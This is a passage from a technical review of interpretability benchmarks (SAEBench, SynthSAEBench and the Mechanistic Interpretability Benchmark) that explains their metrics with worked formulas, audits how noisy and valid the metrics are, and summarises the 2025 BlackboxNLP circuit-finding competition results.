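| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Nov. 2026 | SAE features | Qwen2.5-32B or Mistral Small | Whichever model didn't explain | AUROC |

The average score of 0.16 for OpenAI's neurons and SAEBench's 0.84 are on different scales. The first is a correlation, where guessing scores about 0, and the second comes from a balanced yes-or-no test, where guessing scores about 0.5. Some changes in method were made for practical rather than scientific reasons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses GPT-3.5 as the judge because simulation requires the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible answer, and OpenAI's public interface didn't return them for GPT-4.

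Chen's experiment on OpenAI's 400 neurons shows how much the judge alone can affect scores. With the same neurons, texts and GPT-4 explanations, the average score was 0.125 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama as judge, 0.160 with GPT-4 and 0.197 with Jev. A chart that used GPT-4's score for 2023 and Jev's for 2026 would show a 23% improvement, even though the explanations were identical.

Jev's lead is also weak evidence of better judgment. Most of it comes from telling active passages from inactive ones, and it disappears when Chen compares the order of the predictions instead of their size. The developer doesn't disclose Jev's training data, which could include OpenAI's public scores. The gap between Llama and GPT-4 is less certain, since GPT-4 did better on just over half of the neurons.

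A latent's interpretability can also be scored without generating an explanation, so that the result doesn't depend on the explainer. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) presents two such scores. One is intruder detection, in which a judge sees several texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. A better judge could still raise the score.

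A series of comparable scores over years would need a fixed set of texts and a judge with public weights, so that nobody can withdraw or update it. Researchers could then change only the explainer to measure progress in explanation, or only the SAE to measure progress in finding features. A frozen judge may be unable to apply a subtle description, so at some point better explanations would stop earning higher scores. Researchers could then score the same explanations with the old judge and its replacement, and use the difference to link the two parts of the series. Chen's three judges provide one such link for the 2023 neurons, but the scores since then come from other models, texts and formulas.

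## SAEBench and the reliability of its metrics

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and have latents that are easy to describe, yet be little help in finding or changing a particular concept. Karvonen and colleagues therefore combined reconstruction and explanation scores with tests on specific tasks in SAEBench, a suite of eight metrics. They released a beta version in December 2024 and the full version in March 2025, and published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, that July. In May 2026 Chanin, a SAEBench co-author, called it the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs, but found that most of its metrics are too noisy for the small comparisons researchers make with them.

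### The suite

SAEBench has four groups of metrics. Loss recovered measures reconstruction, and an automated explanation score measures interpretability. Sparse probing and feature absorption measure concept detection, which is how well single latents match human-labeled concepts. The last group, feature disentanglement, tests whether different concepts have different latents. Its metrics are spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP), unlearning, and RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing others.

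Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on middle layers of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and one of six target sparsity levels. They trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, so differences in scores should mostly reflect design, size or sparsity. The researchers advise against combining the eight metrics into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

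### Detecting a concept

*Sparse probing* tests whether an SAE has a latent for a known concept, such as French text. The tester finds the latent whose average activation differs most between French and other texts, trains a simple classifier on that latent alone, and measures its accuracy on new texts. The test can also use the best two or five latents. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, including identifying a person's profession from a biography and a programming language from code. SAEs score clearly higher than raw entries of Gemma's activations, which score 0.65 on the same test, but the scores of different SAEs fall within a narrow range.

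Training SAEs to be sparse encourages a fault called *feature absorption*. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by building "starts with S" into the "short" latent and leaving the general one off. The general latent might then activate on 95% of words that start with S and fail on the rest for no obvious reason, which would mislead a researcher who relied on its label.

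To measure absorption, the tester trains a probe to find the direction for "starts with S" in the model's activations. If the general latent contributes *M* along that direction and other latents contribute *A*, the absorption score for a word is

absorption = A / (A + M)

If the general latent contributes 0.1 on "short" and the "short" latent contributes 0.3, the score is 0.75. A word scores 0 if the general latent accounts for the whole signal. SAEBench averages the scores over many words and reports 1 minus the average, so that higher is better.

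### Separating one concept from another

Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The tester trains it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. The tester then sets the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and tries the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

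SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained without the bias. For example, if removal raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 and the unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4. A high score requires the SAE to keep gender in a few latents that carry little information about professions.

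Targeted probe perturbation applies the same idea to several classes at once. The tester trains one probe for each of five professions, then removes the latents that matter most to one of them:

TPP = loss of accuracy for the targeted probe − average loss for the others

If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, the score is 0.17. The tester must choose how many latents to remove for both SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues tried values from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results, because a person could still inspect that many by hand.

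In the *unlearning* test, the tester tries to make the model forget dangerous biology by finding latents that are often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and forcing them to a negative value whenever they activate. The model then answers questions about dangerous biology and about unrelated subjects such as geography. The result is the lowest biology accuracy among the settings that keep accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99%. If one setting lowers biology accuracy to 60% and geography accuracy to 97%, and another lowers them to 75% and 99.5%, the result is 75%. Gemma-2-2B performed well enough to be tested on only one of the existing sets of unlearning questions, so this metric covers a single subject.

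### Matryoshka SAEs and the choice of metric

Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in December 2024. The name refers to nested Russian dolls. The latents are in a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Leaving out any sparsity penalty, the training objective is

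Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where *x̂ₘ* is the copy made by the first *m* latents and the sum runs over the group sizes. The smallest group has no room for a separate latent for every word, so it does better with general latents such as "starts with S", and these have to be active on "short" too. This should reduce absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction at L0 values below 100, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs. But at the L0 values researchers usually choose, the largest Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B had the best scores for absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and the best or nearly the best for sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues put the lead on SCR and absorption at 30–40%.

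Whether larger dictionaries score better also depends on the metric. Increasing dictionary size generally improved reconstruction and explanation scores for every design, but worsened absorption and SCR for most. Karvonen and colleagues suspect the cause is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one concept among several narrower latents. Larger Matryoshka SAEs generally scored better on SCR and only slightly worse on absorption.

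A researcher who judged only by reconstruction would therefore have rejected the design that did best on disentanglement. But that design's advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and it had no lead in SCR on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work well.

### Changes to the suite

In the beta version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs, the original design, seemed to show less absorption than others. When Karvonen and colleagues trained them with an improved recipe, they showed the most. The researchers believe the earlier SAEs' absorption scores looked good because many of their latents were never active.

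The absorption metric also changed. The beta version looked for a single other latent that supplied at least 40% of the signal, while the full version allows for many absorbing latents and measures their combined share. Absorption scores from the two releases therefore aren't comparable, even for the same SAE. Neuronpedia, which hosts the results, lists the releases separately.

After publication, the suite gained *sae-probes*, a 113-task version of sparse probing from a study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues. This version chooses each probe's settings more carefully, by testing them on held-out data. *SAE Probes Benchmark* is a separate package with the same tasks.

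SAEBench's code and the software it depends on keep changing. According to *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the project's software page, a frozen version reproduces the paper's results. Without that version, a software update can break a test. For example, Chanin had to repair the RAVEL code after a widely used library changed the format of one of its outputs.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

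Karvonen and colleagues wanted every metric to be reproducible. Chanin measured how much the scores depend on the random seed by running six of the suite's tests, with five different seeds each, on a single 65,000-latent SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. The SAE never changed, so any spread in its scores was noise from the test.

If a test has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Chanin estimated *s* from only five runs, so he used a cautious multiplier of 2.78 for 95% confidence:

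smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
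| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Sparse probing is three times noisier with one latent than with five, and Karvonen and colleagues used one latent for their main sparse probing results. These thresholds are a rough guide for other SAEs, because the noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs Chanin tested.

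Suppose a researcher proposes a new SAE design that scores 0.805 on sae-probes with five latents, while the old one scores 0.800. The improvement of 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.008 and is about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the difference, 0.0028. Because the noise estimate comes from so few runs, the scores of two equally good SAEs would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. The new design may be better, but this comparison is weak evidence of it.

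Larger gains can also be noise. For a 16,000-latent SAE from the same collection, the published TPP score with 10 latents removed is 0.025, while Chanin's five runs on the same SAE averaged 0.037. The same gap between two SAE designs would make one look nearly 50% better than the other.

Averaging repeated tests reduces this problem, and four tests of each SAE halve the random error. Karvonen and colleagues had also advised researchers to compare designs at several levels of sparsity, partly to avoid mistaking noise for progress. But researchers have to train an SAE again to measure how much its score depends on randomness in training, since repeated tests of the same trained SAE can't reveal this.

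### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin next evaluated SAEs at different points in training. The first group had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with 50 or 100 active latents each. He trained them on 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 checkpoints of each, expecting scores on a good metric to rise as the SAE learned.

Most metrics rose as the SAEs trained, but SCR and TPP often fell. With 50 or more latents removed, both fell for all four SAEs. With 10 removed, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin considers this a clear sign of a bad metric, because it implies that an SAE gets worse as it trains.

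A falling score isn't conclusive by itself, because longer training could make an SAE split concepts among more latents and so really make it worse at isolating them. Karvonen and colleagues explained the lower SCR scores of larger SAEs similarly. They had also warned that the ranking of designs breaks down when 500 latents are removed. But TPP declined even with 50 removed, which is within the range they considered stable.

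### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers more often need to compare SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. He trained each variant from three random starts, for a total of 12 SAEs. He then calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, the random start and the checkpoint.

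Only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, counting the same metric at different settings as separate scores. In these seven, the choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation, which would happen less than once in 1,000 tries if the scores were pure noise. Four of the seven are basic statistics, such as squared error and the share of latents that are ever active. The others are sae-probes with one and with five latents, and one of RAVEL's scores. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR with 10 latents removed, each of the three random starts produced a different winner. If the winners were picked at random from the four variants, all three would differ about 38% of the time, so Chanin treats this only as an illustration.

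The metrics also disagreed about which variant was best. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two metrics rank SAEs in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Averaged across pairs of metrics, it was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

Low agreement between SAEBench's metrics is partly by design, since a suite of diverse metrics is useful only if they measure different things. The finding about Matryoshka SAEs depends on such a disagreement. But the rankings of the similar SAEs by sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, even though those scores are supposed to measure much the same thing. With only four SAEs, though, a single swap in the order changes the correlation a lot.

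The four variants may also be about equally good at everything except reconstruction, where squared error ranked them in the same order from every random start. If so, there was little difference for the other metrics to measure. Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, so this experiment can't show whether the metrics missed real differences.

### Building 16,384 known features

Artificial data avoids that problem because its makers know the right answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created a standard set of artificial activations that are more realistic than the small examples in earlier work. They build each activation from known features as follows:

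1. Draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions and adjust them to reduce their overlap.
2. Give each feature a frequency. The most common are active in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in about 1 in 2,000.
3. Arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 family trees. Each parent has four children, down to the third generation below the root, and a child can be active only when its parent is. Only one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
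4. For each activation, draw the set of active features, with some mild correlations among them, and a strength for each. Add up their directions in proportion to those strengths, plus a small constant vector.

The trees imitate the relationships between concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A dog is always an animal and never a bird, and a stronger "dog" signal makes the "golden retriever" signal stronger. On average, 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the feature directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B.

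They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. To compare the latents with the true features, they pair each latent with a different feature and average the cosine similarity of their directions. They also treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and compute an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

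No SAE design matched simple probes trained on the correct labels, which had an average F1 score of 0.97. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, at about 0.88. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstruction but poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well. The researchers conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstruction.

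### Checking the metrics against the known features

For the last part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations and built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A sparse probing task, for example, was to detect whether feature 1,347 was active. A valid test should give higher scores to SAEs whose latents lie closer to the true features. These are the rank correlations between the test scores and the average similarity to the true features:

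| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features the SAE has no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, though with 16 latents nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 even when its features were far from perfect. SCR was fairly accurate with 10 latents removed, but with 500 removed it gave better SAEs lower scores. Even with 10 removed, it had a serious flaw, because 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored an artificial SAE that Chanin included, which represented the first 4,096 features exactly.

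TPP's correlation with the ground truth was about zero when 10 latents were removed. The correlation improved when more were removed, but at those settings TPP fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, so no setting passed both checks. TPP also correlated more strongly when the test used rare features outside the 4,096 that the SAEs had room for, which suggests that it measures something other than how well an SAE has learned its features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

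Three of the metrics Chanin recommends instead (sae-probes, sparse probing and the explanation score) measure only when latents are active, so they don't detect errors in the directions that latents add to the SAE's copy of the model's activations. In a smaller set of tests on a Gemma SAE, he shuffled these directions, so that each latent was active at the right times but contributed the wrong direction. The SAE's score on sae-probes stayed at 0.881, and its sparse probing and explanation scores barely changed. Its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero, and its score on RAVEL, which Chanin also recommends, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A researcher who wants to change a model's behavior with an SAE therefore needs a test that uses the latents' directions.

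An SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes, only 0.136 below the normal SAE's 0.881, so a difference of 0.008 is more important than it looks.

### Does the Matryoshka result hold up?

The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs. TPP, one of the metrics on which they led, failed at every setting, and Chanin didn't test absorption, because that metric diagnoses a particular fault instead of measuring overall quality. The evidence on SCR is more mixed. Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents, a setting at which SCR still tracked the ground truth in the artificial test. The smallest reliable difference at that setting is about 12% of the audited SAE's score, and the reported lead was 30–40%, so test noise alone is unlikely to explain it.

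SynthSAEBench also supports this, since Matryoshka SAEs again had better features than their reconstruction scores would suggest. However, Korznikov and colleagues had found that four SAE designs, including Matryoshka, ranked in the same order on reconstruction and feature recovery when 20 latents were active. Training may explain the difference, because many latents in Matryoshka SAEs stop activating at low L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the training for SynthSAEBench so that fewer did.

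The artificial data also favors Matryoshka SAEs to some extent, because two-thirds of its features belong to hierarchies, which these SAEs are designed to handle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the same ranking with deeper hierarchies, but didn't report results for data without hierarchies. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how hierarchical or correlated they are. Some features may not be single directions.

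They therefore present SynthSAEBench as a minimum standard. An SAE that fails on data made to suit SAEs is unlikely to succeed on a real model, but one that passes still has to be tested there. The choice of artificial data can also affect how reliable a metric appears. When Chanin made features active 1.5 times as often, the correlation between SCR and feature quality fell to −0.10, and when he made their strengths vary more, it rose to 0.90. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, and it isn't known which version of the data is closer to Gemma-2-2B.

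## Scoring circuits in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

SAEBench compares only sparse autoencoders. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025 and presented at ICML that July, covers a wider range of methods in two tracks. In one track, researchers look for where a model stores a single quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. In the other, they look for circuits, and a method scores well if the parts of the model it selects behave like the whole model.

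### Tasks, models and altered prompts

The circuit track has four tasks. The first uses the Mary-and-John sentences, and the second is arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. The third uses multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The fourth uses grade-school science questions, split into an easy set and a hard set with separate scores.

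The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues tested each model only on tasks that it does reasonably well. Qwen and Gemma also split numbers into single digits, so only Llama was tested on arithmetic. This leaves 11 of the 20 possible pairs of model and question set.

Each prompt has a fixed altered version. For the Mary-and-John sentences, the altered version says "Alice gave an apple to" instead of repeating one of the names, so a circuit has to account for how the model uses the repeated name. Arithmetic prompts get different numbers, and multiple-choice questions get new answer labels or a new order of answers.

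Researchers develop their methods on public data, then upload circuits to be scored on a private test set. The results go on a public leaderboard.

### From one circuit to a score for a method

To test a circuit, MIB leaves its connections alone and gives everything outside it the activations from the altered prompt. Let *m* be the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

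where the empty circuit has no connections left intact. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4.0, the empty circuit has no preference and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9.

Adding connections usually makes a circuit more faithful, so one such number says little about the method that found it. MIB therefore tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. If *k* is the share of connections and *f(k)* the faithfulness at that size, the two scores for a method are

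CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 with 10% of the connections, 0.9 with 50% and 1 with all of them. From 10% to 50%, faithfulness averages 0.7 over a width of 0.4, which adds 0.28 to CPR. From 50% to 100%, it averages 0.95 over a width of 0.5, which adds 0.475. CPR over the whole range is therefore 0.755. The distance from 1 averages 0.3 in the first part and 0.05 in the second, so CMD is 0.12 + 0.025, or 0.145. When faithfulness stays at or below 1, the two scores always add up to the width of the range, which is 0.9 here.

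CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the parts working against the right answer can outscore the full model. If the circuit with 50% of the connections reached a faithfulness of 1.6, CPR would rise to 1.07, while CMD would get worse. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the connections that help the right answer most, and for CMD they keep those with the largest effects in either direction.

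They consider both scores valid, but only CMD measures how closely a circuit matches the model. In their preprint, the highest CPR was 3.70, for the Mary-and-John task in Gemma. On average across sizes, those circuits favored the right name more than three times as strongly as the full model did. They would be useful for strengthening the behavior but are a poor description of what Gemma does.

### How methods choose connections

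Most methods in MIB estimate how important each connection is and keep the top ones. The direct way to estimate importance is activation patching, which patches each connection in turn and measures how much the logit difference changes. This takes at least one run per connection, and larger models have far more connections. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that needed more than a week, so they have activation patching scores only for the two smallest of the four models and for a small model built for the benchmark.

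*Attribution patching* replaces these experiments with an estimate from calculus:

estimated effect = (a − a′) × slope

where *a* and *a′* are the activations on the original and altered prompts, and the slope is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation. Suppose an attention head outputs 2.0 on the original sentence and 0.5 on the altered one, and each unit of output raises the logit difference by 0.4. The estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. A model can compute the slopes for all its connections at once, so the method needs only a few runs however large the model is.

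The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from 2.0 to 0.5, which is often false. *Integrated gradients* improves the estimate by averaging the slope at several points in between, five in MIB. If the average slope in the example were only 0.25, the estimate would drop to 0.375. One version changes only the model's input, in five steps, and lets the later activations change as a result. A slower version takes five steps separately for each layer, or 60 in total for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small.

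All these methods score one connection at a time, which can mislead when a model has backup parts, as GPT-2 small does. *Mask learning* gives each connection a setting between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept), then trains all the settings together to keep the model's output nearly the same with as few connections as possible. For the larger models, the version in MIB needs more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor has.

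### Scores at launch

These are CMD scores from the published paper, where a dash means that Mueller and colleagues didn't run the method:

| Method | GPT-2: names | Llama: names | Llama: arithmetic | Llama: colors | Llama: easy science | Llama: hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | – | – | – | – | – |
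| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients (each layer) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 | – | – | – | – | – |

Random circuits score about 0.7 on every task, only slightly better than the 0.75 that a method would score if it recovered nothing with up to half of the connections.

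The methods are far better than random, but on the Mary-and-John task they were already so good when MIB launched that the benchmark can hardly measure further progress. A new method could improve on attribution patching by at most 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Llama, and the published scores have only two decimal places. Arithmetic leaves even less room for improvement. The color and science questions leave more, especially the hard science set, where the best score in the table is 0.18.

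The scores for color questions are less certain because each test set has only 50 of them. These scores also changed between versions of the paper. On Llama's color questions, attribution patching scored 0.18 in the preprint, behind integrated gradients on inputs at 0.14, but it scored 0.09 in the published version and was ahead.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients on inputs performs best on average. On CMD, its lead over plain attribution patching is slim, at 0.068 against 0.075 across the 11 combinations. Without the Mary-and-John task in Qwen, where the scores were 0.02 and 0.15, attribution patching would be slightly ahead, and it takes less compute. The evidence is much stronger on CPR, where integrated gradients scored better in all 11 comparisons.

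A method can also have a CMD near zero and still fail to find small circuits. Both formulas weight each range of sizes by its width, so circuits with more than half of the connections determine half of the score, while those with under 1% determine less than a hundredth of it. A method could fail completely at every size up to 1%, match the model perfectly from 2% onwards and still have a CMD of 0.014. The circuits that a person could read through and explain are usually small, and MIB's scores are least informative about those. Calculating the area with size on a logarithmic scale would give small circuits more weight and might show differences between methods that now look equally good.

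### A model with a known circuit

A circuit can be faithful but still wrong. To check for this, Mueller and colleagues added a fifth model with a known circuit, following the approach of InterpBench, a collection of such models that Rohan Gupta and colleagues built in 2024. Mueller's team trained the new model, which has six layers with four attention heads each, to do the Mary-and-John task with a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. Because they know which connections belong to the circuit, they can use the AUROC to score how well a method ranks those connections above the rest.

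| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, names in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (each layer) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Mask learning | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random connections | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Activation patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than random selection at finding the known circuit. Information flow routes, a method that never intervenes in the model, looks for connections where the output of one part resembles the input of the next. Its CMD on GPT-2 small was far worse than that of integrated gradients on inputs, but the two methods found the known circuit equally well.

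Mueller and colleagues suggest that activation patching may have scored worse because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. The known circuit also provides only one test, on a small, artificial model. Random selection should score about 0.5 but scored 0.44, which suggests that gaps of a few hundredths mean little. Even so, the disagreement is large enough that a good CMD shouldn't count as evidence that a method has found the right connections.

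The artificial model is also MIB's only test of whether a circuit is complete, meaning that it includes every part the model uses. On the other models, a circuit can score well even if it omits backup parts that happened not to matter in the test. Some researchers have measured completeness by removing the circuit and checking whether the rest of the model fails. Mueller and colleagues doubt that this works, because removing only some of the important parts is often enough to make a model fail.

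### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods. They averaged the importance scores from attribution patching and both versions of integrated gradients, so that errors in one might cancel errors in another. They also used the scores from integrated gradients on inputs as a starting point for a slower mask-learning method. Their best entry averaged the scores from all four methods.

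Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the usual importance scores but changed how they selected connections. The same connection could seem to help the right answer in one sample of prompts and hurt it in another, so they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose scores switched between positive and negative. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful connections and filled the rest with those that had the largest effects, helpful or harmful. Finally, they used an optimization program to choose all the connections together instead of adding them one by one, as is usual. Several members of this team had helped create MIB, and Arad and Belinkov also helped run the competition.

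The third team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single connections.

All three teams submitted results for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small and Qwen:

| Method | GPT-2: CMD | GPT-2: CPR | Qwen: CMD | Qwen: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (inputs), existing method | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Hybrid of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
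| Improved selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The hybrid had the best CPR on both models, and improved selection had the best or tied for the best CMD. Arad and colleagues say there was no clear winner, since the best method depends on the metric. They also describe all the entries as comparable to or better than the strongest existing methods, which is too generous. The path method did well on GPT-2 small but was little better than random on Qwen. Improved selection had a CMD of 0.45 on Llama's color questions, where attribution patching had scored 0.09.

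The best entries' gains in CMD are no larger than the difference between test sets. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private-test results, but their CMD scores for the existing methods are identical to those in the main results of the MIB paper. The preprint of that paper listed private-test scores separately. In it, integrated gradients on GPT-2 small had a CMD of 0.03 in the main results and 0.02 on the private set. An entry scored on one set may therefore not have beaten a method scored on the other. The hybrid's gains in CPR are too large to explain this way.

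Many results are also missing. Mondorf's team and Brunello's team each covered 3 of the 11 combinations, and Nikankin's covered 9. Nobody submitted circuits for Llama's science questions, which had the most room for improvement, or for the model with the known circuit. Arad and colleagues caution that the gaps don't necessarily mean the methods need a lot of computation, since some teams may have had little access to hardware before the deadline. They didn't compare running times, so a method that needs a hundred times as much computation gets the same credit as a fast one.

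### Results since the competition

Llama's science questions got a new result in January 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a variant of attribution patching that changes how slopes pass through some of the model's operations. Averaged over three runs, RelP had the best CMD on three of Llama's five question sets and the second-best on the other two. This is some evidence of progress on the harder tasks, but the scores for the older methods came from the original MIB paper instead of a new run, and at least one of those scores had halved between versions.

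Arad and colleagues left the leaderboard open to new entries, but the BlackboxNLP workshop has since turned to checking existing results. In the call for papers for October 2026, the organizers, including Mueller and Arad, invite researchers to reproduce well-known findings with random baselines and proper statistics. One of their reasons is that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The call doesn't include another MIB competition.

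### Criticisms of faithfulness

Mueller and colleagues themselves call faithfulness "a fuzzy and unbound metric". One problem is that it depends on the choice of altered prompts. Joseph Miller and colleagues argued in 2024 that measures of circuit quality are not robust to such choices. MIB fixes the choice, which favors methods that use the same alterations. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a better CMD when it used activations from the altered prompts (0.03) than when it used average activations (0.29). On the known circuit, where the correct connections don't depend on how they are tested, average activations did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73.

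A more basic objection is that finding a circuit is only the first step towards understanding it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that MIB and similar benchmarks test whether researchers can locate a circuit, while explaining what its parts do still largely requires human analysis. It proposes a benchmark that uses models from InterpBench and requires AI agents to supply the explanation. MIB gives no credit for explanations, so Wang and colleagues' account of what each group of heads in GPT-2 small does would score no higher than a bare list of the same connections.

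## Scoring the location of causal variables

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what quantity each part holds. MIB's other track tests whether methods can find such a quantity, called a causal variable. The variable comes from an algorithm that researchers think the model may follow, such as the carried digit in schoolbook addition. A method scores well if it finds features that behave like the variable when an experimenter changes them.

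### Swapping the carried digit

To add 17 and 25 by hand, a person adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47 the carried digit is 0. Someone who used that 0 while adding 17 and 25 would get 32. Mueller and colleagues try to cause the same mistake in a language model:

1. Run the model on "30+47=" and save its activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on "17+25=" as far as the same layer and token.
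3. Rewrite both activations in new coordinates, and copy across only the coordinates that supposedly hold the carried digit.
4. Convert the result back to an ordinary activation and let the model finish.

If those coordinates hold only the carried digit, the model should answer 32. An answer of 42 would suggest that the model doesn't use them for this sum, and an answer of 77 would suggest that they hold the whole result of 30 + 47.

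This swap is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching that can replace just part of an activation. Wu and colleagues used the same test and score for the price checks in Alpaca. The score, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer, is called *interchange intervention accuracy*:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[model's answer after the swap = algorithm's answer after the swap]

where the sum runs over N pairs of prompts. MIB leaves out pairs in which the model gets either original prompt wrong, so the score concerns how a model succeeds and not why it fails.

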